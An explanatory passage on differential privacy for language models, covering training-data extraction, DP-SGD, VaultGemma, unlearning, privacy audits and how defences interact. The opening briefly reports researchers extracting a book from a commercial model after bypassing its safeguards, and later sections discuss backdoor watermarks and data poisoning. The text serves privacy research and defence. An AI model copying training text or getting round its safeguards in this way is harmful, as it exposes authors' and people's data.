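Language models can reproduce long passages of their training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8 and 70.3 per cent of the book without a bypass, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4 per cent. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and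 most experiments recovered 10 per cent or less. All four companies have since released newer models, which the study does not cover.

A model memorises a famous novel more easily than a patient's letter because the web contains many copies of the novel. But a model can also reproduce the personal details in its training data.

Developers reduce the risk of leaks by removing personal details before training, deleting duplicate documents and blocking outputs that copy known text. These measures do not guarantee a limit on how much can still leak. A filter removes only the details it recognises, so it might delete a phone number but keep a description that fits only one person in a village. Deleting duplicates reduces the number of training updates a text affects, but a single copy still changes the weights.

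Output filters that look for exact copies also miss close ones. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86 per cent chance of reproducing with at most five small edits.

Filtering the training data does not always prevent memorisation. Google removed certain personal information and other sensitive data from the training text for Gemma 2, but Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) found detectable memorisation in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

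### The definition

Differential privacy limits the effect of every record, so nobody has to decide in advance which records are secret. Let *A* be a training procedure that uses random numbers, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *O* of possible trained models,

P[*A*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × P[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *O*] + δ

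Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small extra probability δ. A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.11, and at ε = 2 it is 7.39.

A survey shows how this works without machine learning. Suppose the clinic asks patients whether they smoke, and each patient secretly gives the true answer with probability ¾ and the opposite answer with probability ¼. A smoker is three times as likely as a non-smoker to answer "yes", so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1, with δ = 0. No single answer proves that a patient smokes, but if 35 per cent of patients answer "yes", the clinic can estimate that 20 per cent smoke, because 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 35.

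δ needs to be very small. A program that published one randomly chosen record out of 10,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, even though it would expose one patient completely. Researchers commonly set δ to around one divided by the number of records.

The guarantee also covers any later use of the model that does not draw on the training data again, a property that *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls post-processing invariance. Suppose an insurer uses the clinic's model to set prices, and a patient would have a 1 per cent chance of a higher price if the clinic had left her record out of training. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, including her record can raise that chance to at most 7.4 per cent, whatever calculations the insurer makes without using her data again.

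### Training with DP-SGD

DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, changes ordinary stochastic gradient descent to satisfy this definition. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, describe a general version. With random sampling, it works as follows:

1. **Sample a batch.** The program includes each record with the same small probability, independently of the others.
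2. **Clip each record's gradient.** It computes a separate gradient for every record in the batch and shortens any that exceed a fixed length.
3. **Add noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate, divides by the batch size and updates the weights.
4. **Account for the total.** A program called a privacy accountant calculates ε for the whole run from the sampling probability, the amount of noise, the number of updates and the chosen δ.

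For example, a model with two parameters might have a gradient of (3, 4) for one patient. Its length is 5, so a limit of 1 scales it down to (0.6, 0.8). An unusual patient with a gradient of (300, 400) also contributes (0.6, 0.8). Adding or removing any patient therefore moves the sum by at most 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the distributions of the noisy sum with and without that patient overlap heavily, as in randomized smoothing.

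Sampling adds protection because an observer who sees no sign of a record in one update cannot tell whether the record was missing from the dataset or only from that batch.

The accountant is necessary because an attacker can combine information from many updates. Suppose the program uses every record in 100 updates, with a noise level of 10. An attacker who averages the 100 noisy sums reduces the noise to 1, so the whole run leaks as much as a single update with a noise level of 1. With δ set to one in 100,000, that gives ε ≈ 4.4. Random sampling would lower ε.

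The training method and the proof of its guarantee are designed together. The accountant's calculation does not use the finished weights, which ordinary training could by chance produce without any guarantee. This is why the method works for large models, where proving robustness by inspecting the weights is difficult. But the guarantee depends on the program sampling, clipping and adding noise exactly as the proof assumes, so developers need to audit their implementations.

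Clipping takes extra memory because the program needs the length of every record's gradient, while ordinary training needs only the batch average. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* that the extra memory in current methods grows with the square of the text length, up to a limit set by the model's width. Their method estimates the gradient lengths from random samples and includes the estimation error in the privacy proof. When they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it performed as well as the usual method and used much less memory and computation.

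### What ε means for an attacker

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let *O* be the set of models that would lead an attacker to conclude that a certain record was in the training data. If the record was there, the probability of *O* is the attack's true positive rate. If it was not, the probability is the false positive rate. The definition therefore gives

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

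The table shows the largest share of members that any attack could find, ignoring δ.

| ε | With 1% false positives | With 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.5% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 30% |

At ε = 8, the bound excludes almost nothing unless the attacker needs to be extremely sure.

Even ε = 2 allows a fairly informative attack. If half the people an attacker tests are members, up to 88 per cent of those the attack flags could be members. If only one person in 1,000 is a member, that limit falls to 0.7 per cent. These limits apply to the best possible attack, and real attacks may be much less accurate.

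A large ε may still help against attacks other than membership inference. McKenna and colleagues note that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, but they cite earlier work in which even larger values were effective against attacks that reconstruct training records.

### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, in September 2025. In the announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) describe it as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where each sequence of 1,024 tokens counts as one record.

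Private training requires very large batches. VaultGemma's noise had a standard deviation, for each parameter, of 0.614 times the clipping limit, which is the maximum length of one sequence's gradient. Across a billion parameters, the noise was about 19,000 times as long as the limit. The gradients from a batch of 1,000 sequences could add up to at most 1,000 times the limit, so the noise would be at least 19 times as long as their sum. Google used about 518,000 sequences per batch.

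Private models tend to be small because every extra parameter adds noise. McKenna and colleagues estimate that with 10^22 arithmetic operations for training, the best size for a private model is about 100 million parameters, compared with 10 billion for an ordinary one. More computing power eventually stops helping unless the developer also collects more data or accepts a larger ε.

VaultGemma trained on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips for 100,000 updates, or about 53 trillion tokens. The dataset held 13 trillion, so training used each sequence about four times on average. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 3 × 10^23 operations. One pass through the same data with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take only about seven times as many, though that model is 27 times the size.

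The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 (an ordinary model of the same size) and GPT-2 (a slightly larger model from 2019). The first three rows are percentage scores from Google's technical report. The last two are from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, in which Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked each model to write Wikipedia articles and used another language model to check what percentage of the articles' claims were correct.

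| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Claims about AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Claims about science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Sinha and McKenna put VaultGemma roughly five years behind ordinary models. The science result is especially poor given that the articles were written after GPT-2's release and were probably in VaultGemma's training data. Private training may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, which also has a newer design and training recipe. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mix of data as VaultGemma and scored 49.4 and 50.3 per cent on the two sets of claims, but it is twice as large.

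The technical report also describes a memorisation test on about a million training samples. When given 50 tokens from a sample, VaultGemma never produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10 per cent of them edited. This result is consistent with the guarantee, but a test of this kind could not prove it.

Ramesh and colleagues were still using VaultGemma to study private pretraining in September 2026. Other developers apply DP-SGD only when they fine-tune an existing model. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) describes a workflow for companies whose threat model covers only the fine-tuning data. The workflow does not protect anything the model memorised during pretraining.

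Private fine-tuning can also prevent a model from learning what the developer wanted to teach it. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims about new AI topics from 32.9 to 37.7 per cent. With private fine-tuning at ε = 8, the share was 31.6 per cent, no better than before fine-tuning.

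The private models often gave false answers instead of leaving out facts they had not learned. Ramesh and colleagues found that these models spread probability over more possible next tokens, which may make false statements more likely. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, did not reveal the problem. On many science topics, the private model had better perplexity than the ordinary one but made more false claims.

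### What the guarantee does not cover

A secret is less well protected if it appears in several records, because the guarantee for *k* records together has an ε about *k* times as large. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counted as a separate record. For a short document with two copies, VaultGemma's ε rises from 2 to 4, and the maximum true positive rate of an attack with 1 per cent false positives rises from 7.4 to 55 per cent. With seven copies, ε is 14, and the guarantee rules out almost no attacks. A single copy of a long document has the same problem, because Google split it into several sequences.

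A model will not necessarily learn a secret that is repeated in its training data. When Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts with ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. VaultGemma was trained with far larger batches, which reduce the effect of the noise, and Sinha and McKenna expect the model to know facts that appear in many sequences. In both cases, the guarantee puts no useful limit on what the model can learn about repeated facts.

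User-level privacy solves part of this problem by treating everything from one person as a single record. Sinha and McKenna recommend it when a developer can tell which data belong to whom, but ownership is often unclear. A forwarded email contains one person's words in another person's account, so removing either account may leave a copy in the dataset. For this reason, *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026), which used user-level privacy for the Enron emails, avoided received, forwarded and duplicated messages.

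Differential privacy also allows a model to learn facts about groups. If the model learns from the clinic's data that night-shift workers have a high risk of diabetes, an insurer could use it to charge all of them more. A worker would face almost the same price whether or not her record was in the data, so the guarantee holds even though she may feel that the model has exposed her.

Private training does not protect secrets in a user's prompt. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 with ε of 2, 4 and 8. At all three privacy levels, an observer who could see the model's internal activations identified the right prompt among 1,500 every time.

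The guarantee for the training data still holds if the weights are stolen, because the proof assumes that the attacker has them. But differential privacy does not prevent the theft, and a thief can still use the model or search it for adversarial examples. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that many services do not need a guarantee that covers the weights, since their users see only the model's outputs. Private prediction, which adds noise to the model's answers, suits these services better, but its guarantee would not hold if the weights were stolen.

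### Unlearning on request

Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR can require a company to delete a person's data, and the company may also have to remove that data's influence from a trained model. Exact unlearning produces the same model as retraining without the deleted records. Certified unlearning allows a small difference. It usually requires the probability of any outcome after unlearning to be close to its probability after retraining, with a bound like the one in differential privacy.

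One way to make exact unlearning faster is to train separate models on separate parts of the data, as in partition voting. If the clinic divides 10,000 records equally among 50 models, deleting one record requires retraining only one model on the 199 records left in its part. However, 100 random deletions processed together would require retraining about 43 of the 50 models, which is almost as much work as retraining them all.

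Other methods estimate how the deleted record affected the weights and subtract that effect. Sosnin and colleagues warn that these estimates can produce inaccurate certificates for neural networks. They also criticise current certificates for bounding the distance between two sets of weights, because that distance does not directly show how much the model's answers can differ.

A differentially private model satisfies a form of approximate unlearning without further training, because its distribution of outcomes is already close to what it would have been without any one record. This works for only a few deletions, because ε adds up across the deleted records. With ε = 0.1 per record, 20 deletions bring the total to 2. With VaultGemma's ε of 2, they would bring it to 40, and the developer would have to retrain long before then.

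Unlearning can keep more accuracy than differential privacy because it does not have to hide every record from the start. But it protects only people who ask for deletion, and only from then on. Anyone who downloaded the old weights can still attack those weights.

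## How can a privacy guarantee be checked?

Only a proof can confirm a privacy guarantee, and the proof applies only if the code satisfies its assumptions. An attack can show that a guarantee is false. Researchers therefore attack trained models, compare the code with the proof, and use software to check parts of the code and the proof.

For a given δ, every training procedure has a true ε, the smallest value for which the definition of differential privacy holds. A proof gives an upper bound on this value, and an audit gives a lower bound. If the clinic has a proof that ε is at most 8 and an audit shows that it is at least 3, the true value is between 3 and 8. If an audit shows that ε is at least 10, either the proof or the code is wrong.

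Developers would like the true ε to be far below the proven one, because strong guarantees reduce accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites private CIFAR-10 classifiers that reached 60 per cent accuracy with a proven ε of about 1 and over 80 per cent with a proven ε of about 8. But it notes that audits of DP-SGD have come within about 30 per cent of the proven ε under a range of threat models, so a better proof could not lower the proven value much in those cases.

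### How an audit works

Most audits use canaries, which are marked records that the auditor adds to the training data. The basic procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a canary that stands out, such as an image with the wrong label.
2. Train many models with the canary and equally many without it.
3. Use some of these models to choose a rule for guessing whether the canary was present, such as "present if the model's loss on it is below 2.64". Then discard those models.
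4. Apply the rule to the remaining models and count the true and false positives.
5. Calculate a lower confidence limit for the true positive rate (TPR) and an upper one for the false positive rate (FPR).
6. Convert these limits into a bound on ε:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

The formula rearranges the limit on membership inference from the previous section. Suppose the rule flags 230 of 1,000 models trained with the canary and 3 of 1,000 trained without it. With 95 per cent confidence, the true positive rate is at least 20 per cent and the false positive rate at most 1 per cent. If δ is negligible, ε is at least ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3. This refutes a claimed ε of 2, which would allow a true positive rate of at most 7.4 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

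Without the confidence limits, the same counts would give an estimated ε of 4.3. A single true positive with no false positives would give an infinite estimate, though one correct guess could be luck. The limits also cap the ε that an audit can establish. If an attack made no mistakes on 1,000 models of each kind, the auditor could conclude only that ε is at least 5.6.

Auditors discard the first set of models in step 3 because choosing the rule and measuring its success on the same models tends to overstate the leak.

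### An audit that exposed a bug

In 2022, Stevens and colleagues released code for backpropagation clipping, a new private training method. It reached 98.9 per cent accuracy on MNIST with a claimed ε of 0.21, about 30 times better than the state of the art. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited it in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), using a mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in one corner.

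They trained 100,000 models with this image and 100,000 without it. Their rule produced 4,922 true positives and 174 false positives. Even with extremely cautious confidence limits, which put the true positive rate at 4.49 per cent or more and the false positive rate at 0.27 per cent or less, ε had to be above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. About 1,000 models, or eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99 per cent confidence, but they trained more, partly to get a clearer graph.

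The bug was in the calculation of how much noise to add. The program averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 images, which divided each image's gradient by 4,096 before clipping. The noise was then set as if each clipped gradient were 4,096 times smaller than the clipping limit, although clipping still allowed it to reach the limit. The noise was therefore too small by a factor of 4,096. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began correcting the noise.

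Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar errors in other code. They suggest checking that the length of a batch's total gradient never exceeds the batch size times the assumed maximum length for one record's gradient. This simple check requires no attack, and the faulty code failed it.

An audit can detect a privacy violation but greatly underestimate it. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) tested a program with a claimed ε of 1.27 that clipped the average gradient of each batch instead of each record's gradient. Standard audits gave lower bounds on ε below 10, which might suggest that some privacy remained. A method that used the whole trade-off between true and false positives showed that ε was above 35.

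### Auditing with one training run

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that uses thousands of canaries in one training run, since training a large model thousands of times is impractical. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and scores each canary by how likely it is to have been in the training data. The auditor then guesses "present" for the highest scores and "absent" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.

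If δ is zero, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 88 per cent for ε = 2. An auditor who makes 1,000 guesses would then get more than 900 right less than 5 per cent of the time, so an auditor who gets 920 right can reject the claim that ε is 2.

Steinke and colleagues added 5,000 canaries to CIFAR-10 in a white-box audit, in which the auditor sees every update and can give the canaries artificial gradients. For proven ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they measured ε to be at least 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 respectively. The canaries reduced accuracy from 78 to 76 per cent at ε = 8.

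These bounds are loose partly because the method has to allow for procedures that usually leak little but occasionally expose many records at once. Even with simple Gaussian noise and a known ε of 4.38, the method could establish a lower bound of only 2.68. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this gap by accounting for the auditor keeping only the most confident guesses. If the auditor keeps one guess out of a huge number, that guess should almost certainly be right, so its success is weaker evidence about ε. The paper's bounds nearly match the known values for simple Gaussian noise and are stronger than earlier ones for DP-SGD.

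Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, score each canary by adding up how far each noisy update moves in its direction. They estimate ε from these scores directly instead of first turning them into yes-or-no guesses. The scores of absent canaries form a bell curve centred on zero, and those of present canaries form another centred above zero. The widths of the curves and the distance between them determine ε. To allow for sampling error, the auditor uses the smallest ε consistent with the measured scores.

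They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a claimed ε of 8, using a correct program and three with deliberate errors. The table also includes a method that Mahloujifar and colleagues published in 2025.

| Program | Actual ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
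| Twice as many updates as planned | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the planned sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

A result above 8 exposes the error. The newest method detected all three errors, Mahloujifar and colleagues' method detected two, and the 2023 method detected none. But the newest method's bound is valid only if the scores follow bell curves. Agrawal and colleagues support this assumption for DP-SGD with theory and simulations. The 2023 method, by contrast, works for almost any training procedure.

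### Audits of the finished model

A black-box auditor sees only the finished model or its answers, and usually measures a privacy loss (ε) far below the proven limit. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) narrowed this gap by choosing the worst possible starting weights, which the proof allows. With a proven ε of 10, they measured 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10. This method needs many training runs.

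Black-box audits that use one training run are far weaker. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) optimised canaries to make them easier to detect, but for an image classifier trained from scratch with ε = 8, the audit measured only about ε = 0.4. Such an audit could easily miss a serious bug.

A black-box audit can detect a fault but does not show where it is. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes a grey-box approach, which uses some knowledge of a privacy library's internal workings to locate the fault. Reading the code can also reveal problems. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) examined Opacus, Meta's library for private training, and found that recent versions divide the noisy gradient by a number that depends on the size of the dataset. Adding one record can change that number, and the paper shows that this variant can give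 a weaker guarantee than the standard analysis implies.

### Random sampling and shuffling

The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes independent random sampling (Poisson sampling). Most training code instead shuffles the records and splits them into equal-sized batches, so each record appears exactly once per pass.

Suppose the clinic has 10,000 records and uses about 100 per update. With Poisson sampling, each record has a 1 per cent chance of being included in each update, so it has a 37 per cent chance of being left out of 100 updates in a row. The possibility of being left out helps to hide whether a patient's record is in the dataset. Shuffling removes that possibility, because every record must appear in one of the 100 batches. It also makes the batches depend on each other, because a record that appears in one cannot appear in another during the same pass.

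Chua, Ghazi and colleagues showed in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) that shuffling can give a substantially weaker guarantee than Poisson sampling with the same noise. Developers had commonly shuffled their data but reported the ε for Poisson sampling, because shuffling is easier to run and Poisson sampling is easier to analyse. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) describes the same practice in state-of-the-art private training and uses audits to study its effect.

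The first analysis covered one pass through the data. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found substantial gaps over several passes too. It also introduced a way to run Poisson sampling on large datasets by dividing the work among many machines, so developers can now use the sampling method described in the proof. Developers who keep shuffling need a separate proof for shuffling.

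### Machine-checked proofs

Proof assistants are programs that check every step of a mathematical proof. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) introduces SampCert, which uses a proof assistant called Lean to verify basic components of private software. Its proofs show that its code draws whole-number noise from the discrete Gaussian and Laplace distributions, and that this noise gives the stated privacy. They also show that the rules for adding up privacy losses over several steps are correct.

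SampCert's proofs cover working code. Its developers can rewrite the noise generators for speed without risking a privacy bug, because Lean checks the new version too. The resulting code runs faster than an earlier implementation of discrete Gaussian noise.

A type system can check some privacy properties automatically. Ordinary type systems prevent errors such as adding a number to a name. A type system for privacy also tracks how much one record can change each result. If clipping limits a record's contribution to 1 and the program then doubles the total, the limit becomes 2. The type checker rejects a program that adds only enough noise for a limit of 1.

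Such tools work best on short programs with simple guarantees. Xiang and colleagues note that program analysis has mainly dealt with guarantees in which δ is zero, which excludes DP-SGD with Gaussian noise. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), the complexity of DP-SGD also makes it harder to check without running it.

A verified noise generator leaves most of a training program unproven. The program must also select batches as the proof assumes, compute and clip each record's gradient, choose the right amount of noise and count the updates correctly. It needs a reliable source of random bits, and rounding can weaken noise that uses decimal numbers. SampCert's proofs would not have prevented the bug in backpropagation clipping, because even a perfect noise generator would have received the wrong noise level.

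### Tests on language models

Membership inference is harder on large language models than on small classifiers. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that larger models usually train on more data and make fewer passes over it, so each text leaves a weaker trace. Some newer attacks therefore combine the traces of many texts to test whether a whole dataset was used.

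The strongest attacks on individual texts train many reference models, which takes too much computation for the largest language models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) applied such attacks to models with 10 million to one billion parameters. The attacks worked, but their AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that a random text from the training data gets a higher score than a random text from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. Weaker attacks in earlier work had often done little better than guessing.

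Fine-tuning is easier to audit because the dataset is smaller and the auditor can add canaries. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) audited small GPT-2 models after private fine-tuning on the Enron emails with ε of 4 and 8. The measured ε was mostly above 1 when training changed all the weights, but not always with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

Canaries for LoRA must be unusual enough to detect but ordinary enough for the model to learn. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 12B write imitation emails with a setting that makes unlikely words more common. They fine-tuned the model on the Enron emails with 3,000 of these canaries and kept another 3,000 for comparison. They scored each canary by how much its log-probability increased during fine-tuning. These canaries revealed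 considerably more memorisation than earlier types, mainly in models without differential privacy.

Some companies keep a fine-tuned model secret and release only synthetic text from it. To audit such text, Mitchell and colleagues fine-tune a second model on it and check whether that model assigns higher probability to canaries that were in the original training data than to canaries that were left out. This test can detect a canary's influence even if no synthetic email resembles the canary, and it worked better than an earlier test based on word pairs.

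An outsider who receives a finished model cannot add canaries to its training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) instead estimates leakage by comparing existing texts that were in the training data with texts that were not. The auditor must correct for other differences between the two groups. If the texts outside the training data are all newer, for example, an attack might succeed by recognising a text's date without detecting membership.

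### Why a failed attack is not evidence of privacy

A weak attack can miss severe leakage. An auditor who guesses by coin flip has equal true and false positive rates, so the lower bound on ε is zero even if the model outputs its training data on request.

Averages can also hide serious leaks. Suppose an attack identifies one member in 1,000 with certainty and gives everyone else a random score. Its AUC is 0.5005, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing, even though it fully exposes the membership of the people it identifies. The model violates differential privacy for every finite ε if δ is below 0.001.

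Modi and colleagues show that a training procedure can easily defeat current audits. During DP-SGD, their program uses the current model to score how unusual each record is, then filters out the most unusual ones. Two datasets that differ in one record still differ in one record after filtering, so the proven ε stays the same. But canaries are unusual by design, so the filter reliably removes them. Audits that used images as canaries then measured an ε close to zero, and the model lost almost no accuracy.

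The filtered procedure may be more private than the proof shows, or the audits may miss some privacy leaks. Modi and colleagues could not tell which, and they warn that a low measured ε does not guarantee protection against other attacks.

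## Can the defences and their guarantees be combined in one model?

One model can have several defences, but their guarantees do not automatically hold when the defences are combined. Each proof covers a particular training procedure or set of weights, and adding a second defence usually changes one or the other. The developer then has to prove the guarantee again for the combined system.

Adding noise to a model's weights after certified training can invalidate its certificate. In the clinic's alarm score, certified training left the two units with weights of 0.7, and the quick proof bounded the score by their sum, 1.4, which is below the limit of 1.5. Suppose the clinic then adds random noise to the finished weights to protect its patients' privacy, and both weights rise to 0.8. The sum is now 1.6, so the quick proof fails, even though the score still can't exceed 0.8.

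A model can lose its privacy guarantee in a similar way. Suppose the clinic trains a model with DP-SGD and then fine-tunes it on adversarial examples made from the same patients' scans. The privacy proof covers later processing only if that processing does not use the records again. Fine-tuning lets each scan affect the weights again, without clipping or noise, so the proven ε no longer applies to the finished model.

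The clinic can avoid this by creating the adversarial examples inside DP-SGD, where clipping limits each record's gradient for any loss computed from that record. Certified training with interval bounds can therefore also run inside DP-SGD.

### When one defence increases another risk

Robust training can make membership inference easier. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) compares two CIFAR-10 classifiers. The adversarially trained one correctly labels 99 per cent of training images and 87 per cent of test images, while the ordinary one correctly labels 100 and 95 per cent. If an attacker guessed that every correctly labelled image was in the training data, the true positive rate would exceed the false positive rate by 12 percentage points for the robust model, but by only 5 for the ordinary one.

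Robust training makes it easier to tell which images a model was trained on, probably because it keeps the model's answer constant around each training image, which gives each one more influence on the model. Song and colleagues tested six robust training methods, including three forms of certified training, and all six increased this leakage. They measured it as the attacker's advantage, which is twice the gain in accuracy over random guessing. Robust training multiplied this advantage by up to 4.5 on a set of face photographs, 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. One of their attacks used the verified worst-case predictions to infer whether an image was in the training set.

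Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in a survey also titled *SoK*, trace such side effects to overfitting and memorisation. They measure overfitting as the gap between training and test accuracy. A model has memorised a record if it is much more likely to predict that record's label when the record is in the training data. They list factors that influence either, such as the size of the model and the distance between training records and the decision boundary. If a defence changes one of these factors in a direction that helps an attack, they predict a higher risk of that attack.

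The factors often imply opposite effects. Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors, four of which suggest that leakage should fall. The framework correctly predicts that leakage rises only because Duddu, Szyller and Asokan give more weight to the difference between a model's behaviour on training records and on other records, which most inference attacks exploit. They acknowledge that predictions need expert judgement, though experiments supported the two they tested on previously unstudied interactions.

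DP-SGD tends to leave training records closer to the decision boundary and to make the loss change less smoothly. These are the most important factors in how private training affects vulnerability to adversarial examples, and both help an attacker. Most of the studies in the survey found private models easier to fool, although one found that they could be robust with suitable settings. Private training can also distort the gradients that attacks such as PGD follow, which makes a model look more robust than it is under those attacks, but does not make a sound verifier overstate its robustness.

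*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for measuring these side effects. In the paper's tests, adversarial training had no consistent effect on an attacker's ability to infer a person's race or sex, but it seemed to make models easier to copy through queries. On CIFAR-10, copies agreed with the original on about 87 per cent of inputs after the strongest adversarial training, roughly eight percentage points more than after a weaker version. However, the strongly trained model correctly classified only 62 per cent of unaltered images and 19 per cent of attacked ones, so the result may not apply to models that are actually robust.

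### Predicting conflicts with Def\Con

Testing every combination of defences takes a lot of computation. Def\Con, a procedure from Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, predicts whether two existing defences will work together without training a model. It considers them in the order the developer applies them:

1. Do both act at the same stage, meaning before, during or after training? If not, skip to question 3.
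2. Does the later defence change the whole model or dataset? If so, predict a conflict, because it will probably override the earlier one. If not, predict that they are compatible.
3. Does the earlier defence rely on a weakness that the later one reduces? If so, predict a conflict. If not, predict that they are compatible.

Some developers plant a harmless backdoor in a model as a watermark, so they can prove that a stolen copy is theirs. Adversarial training tends to weaken backdoors, so Def\Con correctly predicts that this training will damage the watermark.

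Def\Con was right about seven of eight pairs that earlier studies had tested. Duddu and colleagues then tested 30 new pairs on Fashion-MNIST and UTKFace, a set of face photographs that the model sorts by age. Def\Con identified all 22 compatible pairs but only five of the eight conflicts, which gives a balanced accuracy (the average of the two success rates) of 81 per cent. With better settings, one of the missed pairs no longer conflicted, which raised the figure to 86 per cent. Missed conflicts matter more than the average, because a developer who trusts a wrong prediction of compatibility may release an unprotected model.

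One missed conflict was between adversarial training and pruning, which removes parameters that seem to support a backdoor. Pruning reduced accuracy under attack from 77 to 46 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and from 37 per cent to zero on UTKFace. Accuracy on unaltered images rose to about the level of an undefended model, so an ordinary test would have shown an improvement. Duddu and colleagues tried other settings without success, and suspect that the parameters involved in backdoors overlap with those that adversarial training uses.

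They left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, including adversarial training with DP-SGD. Def\Con predicts that all ten conflict, because it assumes that developers apply the defences unmodified, one after the other. A combined training procedure can avoid the conflict. Their survey cites a 2022 method by Bu and colleagues that builds DP-SGD into adversarial training without violating the privacy guarantee.

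Even if two defences are correctly predicted to be compatible, their certificates may not both hold in the same model. Duddu and colleagues measured robustness with attacks, and for DP-SGD they recorded the calculated ε without testing for leaks.

### How private training limits poisoning

Some defences help each other. Differential privacy limits the effect of each training record, so it also limits what an attacker can achieve by changing a few records. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, describe the attacker's goal with a cost function, which is lower the closer the trained model is to what the attacker wants. Their attacker may know all the training data and the algorithm, but not the random noise.

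If the cost is never negative and δ is zero, changing *k* records can reduce its expected value by a factor of at most e^(*k*ε). This is because *k* records together have an ε of *k*ε, as with repeated secrets, and limiting how much each probability can change also limits how much the expected cost can change. For ε = 0.5 and *k* = 4, the limit is e², or about 7.4. To reduce the expected cost tenfold, an attacker must change at least five records at ε = 0.5 and at least 24 at ε = 0.1.

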